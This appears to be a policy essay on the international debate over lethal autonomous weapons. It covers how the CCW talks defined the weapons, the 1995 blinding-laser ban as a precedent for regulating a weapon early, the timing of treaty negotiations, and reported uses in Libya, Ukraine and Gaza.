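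Campaigners, like governments, placed the weapons in the future. In 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" and treated automatic defence guns and sentry systems as forerunners. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, observe that the autonomous weapons of that time had caused little legal or ethical concern, particularly among the public, and suggest that this may explain why states answered the early warnings without much urgency. Campaigners had good reason not to begin with a gun that protects sailors from missiles. But by using the word "fully", they conceded that existing weapons were something else, and governments could use this to argue that the real ones did not exist.

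### The objection to a broad definition

A broad definition covers weapons that almost nobody wants to ban. According to the United Nations report, several states told the Secretary-General in 2024 that certain automatic air and missile defences should not count as LAWS. They argued that these systems are defensive, that their algorithms are deterministic rather than probabilistic, and that armed forces have used them for decades without legal controversy.

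The appeal to long use is the most persuasive of these arguments, because no navy will give up its last protection against a missile, and a treaty that required this would fail. The other two are weaker. "Defensive" describes how a crew uses a gun, and a gun that can hit a missile can also hit an aircraft with people in it. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, but that output can be wrong.

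France, Chile and Pakistan answered the objection during the August session by distinguishing between describing a weapon and prohibiting it. The rules apply to any weapon that meets the description, but they may permit it. Under the December text, states would prohibit LAWS that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, including those whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as that law requires. For other LAWS, states should restrict the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks, and ensure that somebody can deactivate the weapon in time. A ship's gun that fires for a few seconds at fast objects over open water, with its crew standing by, should easily meet these requirements.

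The answer works for graded rules like these, but it would not have worked for the total ban that campaigners first wanted, which could spare the Phalanx only through a narrower definition or an explicit exception. Even graded rules bring duties to test, review and train, so a government that owns many defensive systems has some reason to prefer a narrow description. India had a similar worry about civilian work. It wanted an assurance that the text would not hinder research, since the technological components of these weapons have many peaceful uses.

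### What delegates settled in 2026

In October 2025, Liu's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* still listed what counts as LAWS among the main disagreements. On 4 September 2026, the GGE adopted by consensus a report that included a characterisation of LAWS. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted the characterisation among the report's positive elements.

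Shortly before the adoption, In den Bosch put on record how the group understood the paragraph, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript. Whether the description covers a system depends on what the system can do, not on its intended purpose or primary function, so a gun gets no exemption for having been built to stop missiles. China had wanted to limit the description to weapons designed to kill people, and India also preferred wording based on design, but the group did not adopt these proposals.

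The text excludes weapons sent against a "specific group of targets", and the ICRC feared that somebody might read this as "tanks in general". Pakistan explained that armies usually define groups by their characteristics, so on that reading the description would not cover a munition released over a wide area to attack anything that fits a profile, which was the weapon that had prompted the talks. The ICRC, Brazil and others preferred "group of specific targets". In den Bosch kept his own word order but recorded that the phrase means a group the attackers themselves have chosen, such as a particular formation. Under this definition, a system that decides which members of a class to attack is a LAWS.

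On that understanding, the small drone that circles over a road and dives on whatever resembles a tank is a LAWS, and so is a Harpy on an open-ended search. But a chair's statement carries less weight than words in the text, and his remarks did not address Brazil's point about how long a weapon may search.

Requiring lethality could also have kept some weapons outside the definition. In August Russia wanted the opening sentence to refer to causing death to a person, because the description would otherwise cover attacks that damaged only infrastructure. A radar-hunting munition might then have fallen outside the definition because its target was equipment. The United States, India and South Korea favoured the milder "with lethal force". Stop Killer Robots would remove "lethal" from the name, since it regards lethality as an effect of a weapon, not a characteristic of it. In den Bosch's statement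 that capability also governs the manner of engagement makes it harder to exclude a weapon on these grounds, because most weapons that can destroy a radar can also kill its operators.

The clearest change since 2018 is that Russia has joined a consensus on the kind of functional description it rejected then. Fielded weapons meet that description. But the characterisation is provisional. In den Bosch called it a working one, Switzerland said it was not the final word on what a future instrument would cover, and Turkey recorded that it accepted the paragraph as descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings. States can still exclude particular types of weapon as they develop the instrument, but they will need consensus either to make an exclusion or to reject one.

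The GGE's full title gives states another means of retreat, because it refers to "emerging technologies". If China is right that nothing long in existence can be emerging, then the talks will stop covering any weapon that has been in service for long enough, and the weapons that remain will always be new or imaginary. When Russia welcomed the GGE's report the following week, it did not repeat the claim that the weapons do not exist. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a preparatory meeting for November, Russia said that it already saw great advantages in LAWS and that it saw no convincing case for "preventive" restrictions on them.

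## Whether a weapon can be regulated before it exists

A government could be right that no LAWS exist and still be wrong that rules should wait. To get from the fact to the policy it needs further premises, which the states that called a treaty premature seldom set out together. Put in order, their argument is:

1. No lethal autonomous weapon exists yet.
2. Nobody can write sound rules for a weapon without knowing how a working example behaves.
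3. In the meantime, the law of armed conflict and each state's own legal reviews of new weapons are enough.
4. Early rules may block useful civilian and military technology.
5. Therefore states should not write rules yet.

Russia used some version of every premise between 2017 and 2024. The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that governments will still be able to write rules once the weapon exists, which is doubtful. Governments usually lose much of their influence over a technology once it is cheap and widely available, according to *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law* (2021), although they have rarely acted before then.

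If we assume that no LAWS exist, we can test the other premises against an earlier treaty. In 1995, the CCW's members banned blinding lasers before any army had fielded them in significant numbers.

### What existed when states banned blinding lasers

A blinding laser burns the retina of the person it hits. Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. It raised the subject again at Red Cross meetings in Lucerne and Lugano, where participants disagreed about whether anyone would build and use such weapons, as Mines Action Canada recounted in *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons for the Current Discussions* (2014).

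In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, recalled in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that there was little discussion because most governments knew nothing of the research and thought the weapons were science fiction. But Britain had already put a blinding laser on warships in the early 1980s, Doswald-Beck noted.

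The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 to discuss whether anyone would manufacture blinding lasers, what injuries they would cause and whether they were legal. Many ministries remained indifferent until the spring of 1995, when Norinco, a Chinese arms company, exhibited a portable laser and advertised injuring an enemy's eyes as one of its major uses. Doswald-Beck thought that this device and an American laser mounted on a rifle helped the campaign for a ban, because ministries could no longer assume that such weapons belonged to the distant future.

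Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), published just before the final negotiations, lists the laser weapons that existed by then. The United States had spent more than $400 million, by some estimates, and had at least five types in prototype. It had sent two of them to the Gulf War but had not used them. On 31 August 1995 it approved a contract for fifty rifle-mounted lasers, which the US Army said could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. Human Rights Watch believed that no country had started full-scale production.

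States adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995, and it took effect on 30 July 1998. The ICRC's *Ban on blinding laser weapons now in force* (1998) called this the first time since 1868 that states had outlawed a weapon before it was deployed on the battlefield. That claim overlooks the British ships and possibly some victims. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reported that the ICRC itself had spoken of an American soldier blinded in 1991 by a flash from an Iraqi bunker while he was looking through a rangefinder.

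The protocol on blinding lasers is therefore a good precedent for writing rules before a weapon is mass-produced, but a weaker one for writing them before anyone has a prototype. Delegates in 1995 could already read a sales leaflet for such a weapon and question eye specialists.

### How much the delegates needed to know

Even so, the delegates made little use of the engineering. Doswald-Beck recalled that nobody suggested describing the weapon's technical characteristics, and the ICRC thought that trying to would cause considerable delay. The protocol prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. The ban would also cover a laser invented after 1995 if its makers designed it for that purpose.

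The delegates also had only a poor measure of blindness to work with. They used a scale of visual acuity, on which people count as seriously disabled if they see no more at 20 feet than a healthy eye sees at 200. A specialist told them that this scale measured blurring, as in cataracts, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. Nobody had yet quantified the kinds of blindness that lasers cause. The delegates kept the figure because no other scale was internationally recognized, but they added a description in words and recorded that they might return to the problem. By 2015, no party had broken the protocol and no state had used a blinding laser in armed conflict, according to *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015).

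Russia answered this precedent in a November 2017 paper, which Thubron quotes in *Russia says an international ban won't prevent it building killer robots*. Russia acknowledged that "there are precedents" but called LAWS a "far more complex and wide class of weapons". In the longer extract in Defense One, it added that humanity had only an approximate understanding of these weapons. Russia had been more willing to act early on lasers. In August 1994 it was one of twelve states that spoke in favour of banning their use to blind, months before Norinco exhibited its laser in spring 1995.

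Campaigners had conceded the difference in breadth. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a November 2015 memorandum to delegates, describes blinding lasers as a certain type of weapon and fully autonomous weapons as a broad class. Human Rights Watch thought this made a ban more urgent, because autonomous weapons could transform warfare and harm far more people. Crootof replied that the group had not considered how the same differences would affect states' willingness to give up the weapons.

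Crootof, a law professor, combined two historical studies into a list of twelve traits that make a ban more likely to succeed. Among other things, it helps if the weapon is ineffective, if armies have another way to do the same job, if people understand its effects well, and if no army yet depends on it. Blinding lasers had many of these traits. States "knew precisely which capabilities they were foregoing", and they could still dazzle enemy soldiers temporarily. Human Rights Watch's own interviews in 1995 had suggested that the lasers had very limited military use. Crootof judged that only the engagement of campaigners favoured a successful ban on autonomous weapons.

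This is a strong objection to a total ban, but it does not support waiting. Crootof wanted states to negotiate a framework convention on autonomous weapons, with protocols on issues such as accountability and proliferation. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) similarly draws on the 1996 rules restricting landmines rather than on the treaty that banned them. Waiting may make one of Crootof's conditions easier to meet, because states may learn enough to draw a clearer line. But it will make another harder to meet, because armies will build the weapons into their forces and become less willing to accept such a line.

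The premise that regulating a weapon requires experience with it is therefore too general. A rule about the reliability of target-recognition software requires experience with the software, but delegates banning blinding lasers mainly needed to know what blindness does to a person. A rule that somebody must choose each target also requires little experience with the weapon, though states would still have to decide how specific that choice must be and how long it remains valid.

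### Goose's five fallacies

In April 2016, at the last of the three informal meetings on LAWS, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch listed what he called the top five fallacies of the discussion. He said that they slowed progress and suggested that this might be deliberate. The fallacies were:

- that states still did not know what they were discussing
- that they had to agree on a definition before going further
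- that formal discussions or negotiations would be premature
- that one week of talks a year was enough
- that existing humanitarian law was sufficient

Goose, who had taken part in seven weapons negotiations in 22 years, said that definitions were almost always the last thing states agreed on, because they determine what a treaty covers. The laser talks fit this pattern. The American delegation said that "specifically designed" covered weapons with functions besides blinding, the French took it to mean weapons with no other function, and the British preferred "primarily". They settled the wording by the committee's final session, eight days before the conference adopted the protocol.

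Goose overstated how far states agreed on what LAWS were, however. He said that delegates already had a common understanding and that a working definition should not be difficult, since the ICRC and the United States had provided theirs. But he described LAWS as future weapons, while the American definition covered guns that navies had used since 1980. The GGE needed another ten years to agree on a working characterisation, though states could have begun negotiating without one.

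Goose argued that formal work would not be premature, because CCW members had already prepared as much as they had before starting formal work on landmines, cluster munitions or blinding lasers. The comparison with lasers supports him. The CCW's preparatory group spent one session on possible new protocols in August 1994 and two working sessions on lasers in January 1995, and the Review Conference then set aside four half-days. Experts had already done much of the technical work on lasers at ICRC meetings, but by 2016 experts had also given dozens of presentations at the informal meetings on LAWS.

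Goose asked for four weeks of talks in 2017. The GGE met for five days that year, and several participants complained to Defense One that the chair, Amandeep Singh Gil of India, had let a general discussion of AI take up the time. States thus lacked knowledge partly because they set aside so little time to acquire it.

### Existing law and national reviews

Goose replied to the claim that existing law was enough by saying that states had heard it before, about landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. The same claim could be made about every weapon that states have banned, including poison gas. He added that if existing law were sufficient, there would be no need for the talks. This goes too far, because states might reasonably meet to clarify how the law applies. The earlier bans show that states have often found general rules inadequate for a particular weapon, though they do not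 prove that this weapon needs a ban.

Under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must examine whether it would be legal. In its 2024 submission, Russia pointed out that the article neither prescribes how to conduct these national reviews nor requires states to publish the results. Russia considered this adequate and saw no need for a common procedure for lethal autonomous weapons systems.

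The duty begins while a weapon is still under study, so lawyers may have to judge it before it works. A government that relies on these reviews accepts that people can reach legal conclusions about a weapon that does not yet exist, so it cannot also maintain that nobody can know enough to write a rule. It also cannot be confident that existing law will suffice for a weapon whose behaviour it says nobody can predict.

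Blinding lasers also show the limits of national legal reviews. American military lawyers concluded that it was legal to blind soldiers deliberately, and an Army legal memorandum of 1994 classed the rifle-mounted laser as a device that targeted optical equipment but could also harm people. On 1 September 1995, Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently. On 5 October the Army received orders to stop the rifle programme. The lawyers may have applied the law competently as they understood it, but the law was unclear, and a national review can provide only one government's interpretation.

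India thought intentional blinding was already illegal. Sweden agreed but still wanted a treaty, arguing in 1994 that a general principle was not enough when states needed a definite conclusion about a weapon. In December 2021, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch made the same argument about autonomous weapons, citing the ICRC's concern that some states might develop and use weapons that others considered unlawful. The two groups added that the people who drafted the Geneva Conventions would have presumed that only humans could apply force.

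Existing law's protection is least certain in the cases delegates found hardest, such as a weapon that usually hits lawful targets even though nobody chose them individually.

### The technology that early rules might block

The GGE accepted part of Russia's 2017 warning about civilian robotics. It agreed that year that its work should not hamper civilian research, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report*.

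States had raised the same worry in 1995. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and these lasers could blind people by accident. Britain said one draft would force it to restrict normal laser use, making other weapons less accurate. The delegates therefore exempted blinding that results incidentally from legitimate use, and required states to take feasible precautions against it. Twenty years later, Human Rights Watch noted that armies had continued to develop laser guidance and that surgeons routinely used lasers to correct eyesight.

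An exemption for incidental blinding weakened the protocol on blinding lasers. The exemption extends to lasers aimed at optical equipment, but a laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person looking through them and leaves the binoculars undamaged. Doswald-Beck argued that such blinding could not count as incidental, but the wording leaves room for dispute. Ten states also wanted to prohibit production. Four others objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate, so the protocol prohibits only use and transfer.

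Autonomous weapons will be harder to separate from civilian technology, because similar software can steer a car and a weapon. Human Rights Watch proposed prohibiting research only on technology that could be used solely for fully autonomous weapons, or that the developer explicitly intended for them. That would protect almost all civilian work, but a government could still develop most of the components and postpone the last step. Crootof expected violations to be extremely difficult to identify, partly because autonomy is hidden inside the machine.

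Concern for civilian technology is a reason to draft a rule carefully, and it may justify a narrower rule or no rule at all. It does not justify waiting until the weapon exists, because the concern will be just as strong then. Navigation software, for example, will be just as useful to car manufacturers after an army has put it in a drone.

### When talks have to begin

The case for waiting also ignores how long treaties take. If a weapon is due in year T, and a treaty takes N years from the start of talks to its entry into force, the talks must begin by year T minus N. Four values of N are useful here:

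- 4 years: blinding lasers, from the CCW's first discussion of written proposals in August 1994 to entry into force in July 1998
- 12 years: blinding lasers, from the Red Cross conference of 1986
- 18 years: LAWS, from the agreement of 117 states in November 2013 to hold talks, recorded in Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, to an assumed entry into force in 2031
- 25 years: blinding lasers, from Sweden's first proposal in 1973

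Thirteen of the 18 years for LAWS have already passed without a CCW instrument. The other five are an optimistic assumption, since the GGE would have to finish by its 2028 deadline, states would have to adopt a binding protocol that year, and enough of them would have to ratify it within three years, about as long as the laser protocol took.

Some military and robotics experts thought in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons could be ready in 20 to 30 years, which puts T at 2032 to 2042. By November 2015, Human Rights Watch thought they were "years, not decades, away". The table assumes this means ten years, which puts T at 2025. The dates in the table are the latest years in which talks could begin.

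| Weapon expected in | N = 4 | N = 12 | N = 18 | N = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (assumed) | 2021 | 2013 | 2007 | 2000 |
| 2032 | 2028 | 2020 | 2014 | 2007 |
| 2042 | 2038 | 2030 | 2024 | 2017 |

If the weapon is due in 2032 and a treaty takes 18 years, talks had to begin by 2014, which is when the informal meetings began. On these figures, the discussion that Russia called premature started just in time. If states wait until the weapon exists, armies will have it for four years before any specific rules take effect at the pace of the final laser negotiations, or for 18 years at the pace assumed for LAWS.

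A defender of waiting could reply that N is not fixed, and that visible prototypes might speed up talks on LAWS. Governments ignored blinding lasers for about two decades of the 25 years, then agreed within 14 months of seeing written proposals, partly because the weapons were about to go on sale. But the last stage was quick because Sweden and the ICRC had spent years preparing for it. Blinding lasers were also easy to give up, whereas a LAWS prototype that impresses generals may make their governments less willing to agree.

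Nobody knows T in advance either, so states have to weigh the risk of starting too early against that of starting too late. If they start too early, they lose time to meetings and perhaps to a draft that delegates later have to rewrite, but if they start too late, armies will already have bought the weapons and trained with them. The formula gives a date for starting talks, not for adopting a text, so a government could begin on time and leave the difficult clauses open until it knew more. It could not accept the formula and also say, as Russia did in 2019, that even discussing the dangers should wait until somebody had produced the weapons.

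The formula assumes that the talks will eventually succeed, but under the consensus rule they may not. Harvard's clinic and Human Rights Watch recommended negotiating through an independent process or the UN General Assembly if the CCW remained blocked, citing the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. That could shorten N, but it would probably leave out the states most likely to build LAWS.

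### The Campaign's own future weapons

Campaigners could not easily dispute that the weapons did not yet exist, because they had accepted it. *Losing Humanity*, which Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic published in November 2012, called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2012) called them "future weapons" in its press release. The summary on Stop Killer Robots' *Losing Humanity* page gives the estimate of 20 to 30 years. *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) and *Advancing the Debate* (2014), both by the same two organisations, repeated that the weapons did not yet exist.

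The call for a pre-emptive ban would therefore need replacing once such weapons reached a battlefield. The more immediate difficulty was that much of the case against the weapons consisted of predictions. In May 2014, Human Rights Watch told the CCW that fully autonomous weapons, which by its own account nobody had built, were "highly unlikely" to be capable of complying with the law of armed conflict. Some governments expected machines to make fewer mistakes than soldiers, and in 2014 neither side could test its prediction.

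Human Rights Watch acknowledged this uncertainty in 2015 and appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against a likely and serious harm. But precaution can also count against a ban if the weapons might spare civilians.

The moral argument was less exposed to the charge of speculation. Human Rights Watch said in 2014 that leaving decisions over life and death on the battlefield to machines would cross a fundamental ethical line. If that is right, leaving those decisions to a machine is wrong however accurately it shoots. People can therefore assess the argument without seeing such a machine, and a government that rejects it needs a reason other than the lack of test results.

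In the Campaign's 2019 *Statement to the CCW Consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Wareham asked why states should discuss "best practices" for weapons that did not exist. The Campaign could consistently raise this objection while seeking a treaty on the same weapons. Best practices are learned from experience, which nobody has with a weapon that has never been used, but states can prohibit such a weapon just by deciding what to refuse.

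## What battlefield use did to the argument

In March 2021, a United Nations panel wrote that lethal autonomous weapons had already been used in Libya. The panel monitored the arms embargo on that country and had no part in the Geneva talks. But its few sentences about a small Turkish drone gave campaigners an official document that placed such a weapon in a real war, which they had lacked since 2013.

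### The drones in Libya

The Turkish company STM makes the Kargu-2, a four-rotor drone that carries an explosive charge and destroys itself when it attacks. In March 2020, forces loyal to the government in Tripoli began an offensive against the army of Khalifa Haftar. The Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

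Photographs of a Kargu-2 in Libya supported the panel's finding that Turkey had broken the embargo. That was the question the panel had to answer, and the answer did not depend on how the drone had flown. The panel gave no date, place or victim for any attack by an autonomous drone. The word "or" in its account means that piloted drones may have done the hunting, and "remotely engaged" suggests that somebody was at the controls. The statement about programming describes what the weapon could do, and an operator can leave such a function switched off.

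The panel also did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone warfare, thought the panel heavily implied it by reporting "significant casualties" among Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, which have human crews. But the panel attributed those losses to piloted drones and autonomous weapons together, and it may have been counting vehicles rather than people. Kallenborn's 2021 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* was cautiously titled *Was a flying killer robot used in Libya? Quite possibly*. Many of the headlines that followed were less cautious and reported the first killing by an autonomous drone.

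STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied it, telling Nikkei Asia that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. Yet STM had advertised the Kargu as an autonomous attack drone with machine learning. A manufacturer has reason to exaggerate a weapon's autonomy in a brochure and to play it down once the United Nations has linked the weapon to a possible historic first, so neither statement is strong evidence on its own. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations thought the event was less new than the panel's choice of words. Armies had used loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike, for years without United Nations experts calling them lethal autonomous weapons.

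The Libyan case shows only that the Kargu-2, which its maker advertised as capable of autonomous attack, was on a battlefield in 2020. Nobody has publicly shown that it chose a target there. Wreckage would not reveal this, because a Kargu-2 leaves the same fragments whether a pilot steered it into a truck or it found the truck by itself. Investigators would need the flight logs, and the army that holds them has little reason to release them.

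Even a complete log might not have changed Russia's position. In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia defined a lethal autonomous weapons system as a fully autonomous unmanned device "other than ordnance" that carries out missions without involving an operator. A drone that blows itself up is arguably ordnance. If so, the definition would exclude the Kargu-2, even if it had found and attacked the soldiers in the convoy by itself. It would also exclude most of the attack drones that Russia and Ukraine have since used against each other.

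### What the war in Ukraine has shown

Electronic jamming has done more than any doctrine to bring autonomy into the war in Ukraine. A pilot who flies a small attack drone by video often loses the picture in the last few hundred metres, where jamming is strongest and the ground blocks the signal. Engineers on both sides responded with software that guides the drone over that distance. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone tracks it and steers itself into it, even if the link fails.

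Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for manually controlled drones. The use of this navigation software is well documented, but a person still chooses the target. Under the description of LAWS that states agreed in September 2026, a drone that only completes such an attack does not count as one.

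Most of the evidence that drones have chosen their own targets comes from people with a stake in the question. The Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* in 2023 that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and had, on a small scale, attacked some of it without human oversight. Saker's account is more specific than anything in the Libya report because it includes a claim of actual use. But Saker wanted to sell drones, and no outsider confirmed a particular strike.

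In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, could search for and select targets by itself. It published details of the drone's components, including a small Nvidia computer powerful enough to recognise objects in video. The components make the capability credible but do not show how often Russian crews relied on it, and Ukraine had an obvious interest in portraying the enemy's weapons as dangerous.

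Swarms are harder to classify. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units were using software from a company called Swarmer to send out small groups of drones. Soldiers chose the target and approved the attack, and the drones then coordinated which would strike and when. The soldiers therefore controlled the choice of target but not the timing, which matters if civilians arrive after the soldiers approve the attack.

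The BONUS artillery shell, an older weapon, provides firmer evidence than any of these drones. Ukrainian gunners have fired this Swedish and French design at Russian armour. It releases two submunitions above the battlefield, and each scans the ground with infrared and laser sensors as it falls and fires at an object that resembles an armoured vehicle. The gunners choose the area but not the particular vehicle. But each submunition searches for only a few seconds, and gunners usually aim at a formation that somebody has already found, so the exclusion for a "specific group of targets" would probably apply.

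Defensive systems are the clearest cases. Israel's Trophy, which protects tanks, detects an incoming rocket and fires at it automatically, because no crew could react in time. It made its first interception in combat near Gaza in 2011, so by a functional definition, autonomous weapons were fighting before the Campaign existed. However, this confirmed use was against rockets, while the Campaign was worried about machines that hunt people.

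### Gaza, Iran and the looser use of the word

Reports from Gaza often appear alongside those from Ukraine, but the best-known one concerns selecting targets for human approval. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

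If the officers' account is right, Lavender is strong evidence that human approval can become a formality. But Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, since it fires nothing and a person authorised each attack. However many people died as a result of its use, it would not be covered by a treaty limited to weapons that select and engage targets by themselves.

Iran stretched the term further. On 2 March 2026, according to the United Nations' machine-generated transcript, its delegate told the GGE that the United States and Israel had used lethal autonomous force against Iranians, and named the MQ-9 Reaper among the weapons. Robert in den Bosch, the chair, stopped the delegate for making a political statement, and the American delegation rejected the accusation. Neither raised the better objection, which is that a crew flies the Reaper by remote control and decides when to fire.

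Observers still disagreed about how to describe the weapons in use. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026), a Reuters report of 3 March, referred to "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons" in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. Three days later Belgium told the GGE that "people are being attacked by AI-driven autonomous systems" and that things once confined to science fiction had become reality (United Nations transcript). Belgium did not name a weapon or a war. The Reuters wording is safer for most of the documented cases, though it would understate what Saker said its drones had done.

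### Whether anyone still says the weapons do not exist

In the United Nations transcripts for 2 March, 6 March and 31 August 2026, and for a preparatory meeting in September, no delegation says that lethal autonomous weapons do not exist. This is limited evidence that governments had abandoned that view, because In den Bosch had asked delegates to skip general statements and keep to the draft. A government could still have held the view without having occasion to say so. But several statements are hard to reconcile with it.

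The American case is the clearest. On 2 March the United States said it regarded LAWS as "including existing weapons systems" that states had used for decades without legal controversy. Its examples were active protection systems such as Trophy, close-in guns such as the Phalanx, loitering munitions and air defences. Ten years earlier, the American delegation had said that no existing weapon was a LAWS.

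This reversal did not bring the United States closer to a treaty. If LAWS include a gun that has protected ships since 1980, a general ban looks absurd, and the long record of use without trouble becomes an argument that existing law is enough. But that record comes largely from machines that fire at missiles in places with few civilians. It is weak evidence about a drone that searches a town for people carrying rifles, because the difficult legal judgement there is whether a person is a fighter, and that question does not arise when a ship's gun fires at a missile.

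India came closest to the older language in March, when it called autonomous weapons "increasingly under development" and spoke of their effect on future conflicts. Mexico said the draft covered systems that "exist now or could be developed in future". Singapore asked delegates who feared the draft was too narrow to name the weapons it would wrongly leave out. That request would have made little sense in 2016, when many delegations agreed that no such weapons existed.

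On 31 August, Turkey, where STM makes the Kargu-2, objected to extending one requirement beyond the period when a system is active in an operation. According to the United Nations transcript, it warned that this could cause practical difficulties for weapons that need some autonomy to finish a mission or protect themselves when an enemy jams or hacks them. Engineers in Ukraine had been solving the same problem, and Turkey was asking other states not to adopt rules that would prevent the solution.

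Ukraine was similarly practical. Its delegate supported the draft as a basis for agreement but asked states to consider "realistic scenarios" for using LAWS, and said any instrument would be effective only if states were ready to accept it. Ukraine has good reason to take this position, because it is defending itself against a larger army and software that gets a drone through jamming saves its soldiers' lives.

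### What opponents of a treaty argued instead

Russia's 2024 submission shows that a state could oppose new rules without claiming that LAWS did not exist. Russia still considered it premature to discuss even "rules of behaviour" for LAWS. But it also listed ways to keep them under human control: limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, as well as testing, operator training and timely deactivation. States put much the same limits into the draft that the GGE discussed in 2025 and 2026.

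A government that can write such a list knows enough to write a rule. Russia objected to being bound by one, since it wanted each state to choose its own "forms and methods" of control. It rejected the term "meaningful human control", saying that it had no general relation to law and only politicised the discussion. It also denied that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience could by themselves justify banning a weapon. These arguments are about who should decide and on what grounds, and more evidence would not resolve them.

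Russia also voted against a General Assembly resolution on LAWS in November 2024, as it had the year before, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). In its submission, Russia had called it counterproductive to move the subject to any other forum, including the UN.

Turkey made the case for non-binding measures in more detail. It wanted the GGE's text to remain a "technical, non-binding reference" and objected each time the draft replaced "should" with "must". Turkey is not a party to the 1977 protocol that requires legal reviews of new weapons, and it did not want to take on that duty by agreeing to a list of elements. It also doubted that most of the draft's obligations had become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. If Turkey is right about custom, existing law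 requires less than Russia and the United States suggest, and the case for a treaty is stronger.

The United States told the preparatory meeting in September that states should use the next stage to work out how existing law applies to LAWS. It proposed voluntary exchanges in which states would describe their own practice, partly because "state practice" was developing quickly. India wanted governments to share best practices on applying the agreed elements at home. In 2019 the Campaign had asked how anyone could have best practices for weapons that did not exist. By 2026 the Campaign could no longer raise that objection, and its opponents could no longer say that there was no practice to regulate.

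Governments also began to use definitions differently. In 2018 a narrow definition allowed a government to say that there were no LAWS, while in 2026 it could keep particular weapons outside the rules. In March, Russia proposed replacing "target" with "manpower", so that a LAWS would be a system that identifies, selects and engages people. The proposal surprised In den Bosch, who checked the interpretation. Unless another paragraph brought it back in, a drone programmed to hunt tanks would have fallen outside the definition, even though tanks have crews. Russia also said that all delegations agreed that states would exclude some categories of system, and it wanted to remove the word "possible" before "exclusion".

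In September, Singapore, which did not rule out binding rules, used "premature" in a new sense, to mean that powerful states would refuse to join a treaty. It told the preparatory meeting that a premature treaty would not be the gold standard the world needed, because it would hardly be effective without the states that had significant capabilities in "the development and operation" of LAWS (United Nations transcript). The reference to operation presupposed that such weapons already existed, which earlier uses of "premature" had denied. Singapore's worry is reasonable, but acting on it would let the states with the most advanced weapons decide when the time is right for a treaty.

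Belgium answered the claim that existing law is enough with an argument nobody could have made convincingly in 2013. It said its commanders wanted a clear framework and weapons with predictable effects because they would be held accountable when a system went wrong. Manufacturers and engineers wanted guidance for similar reasons. The principle that attacks must be proportionate gives limited help to a soldier deciding whether to release a drone over a village. But more detailed rules could help that soldier without being binding, so Belgium's argument supports common standards more directly than it supports a treaty.

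### From a pre-emptive ban to prohibitions and regulations

The Campaign changed its demand before the Libya report appeared. In November 2019 it published the key elements of the treaty it wanted. The treaty would apply to all weapons that select and engage targets based on sensor inputs, a category that includes guns and missiles already in service. States would have a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. They would prohibit systems that could not be used with such control, or that used sensors to target people, and regulate the rest.

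The new demand was therefore not a reaction to events in Libya. With it, the Campaign no longer needed a definition narrow enough to exclude the Phalanx. In May 2021, two months after the Libya report, the ICRC recommended a similar combination of bans and limits. Battlefield reports then made the word "pre-emptive" untenable.

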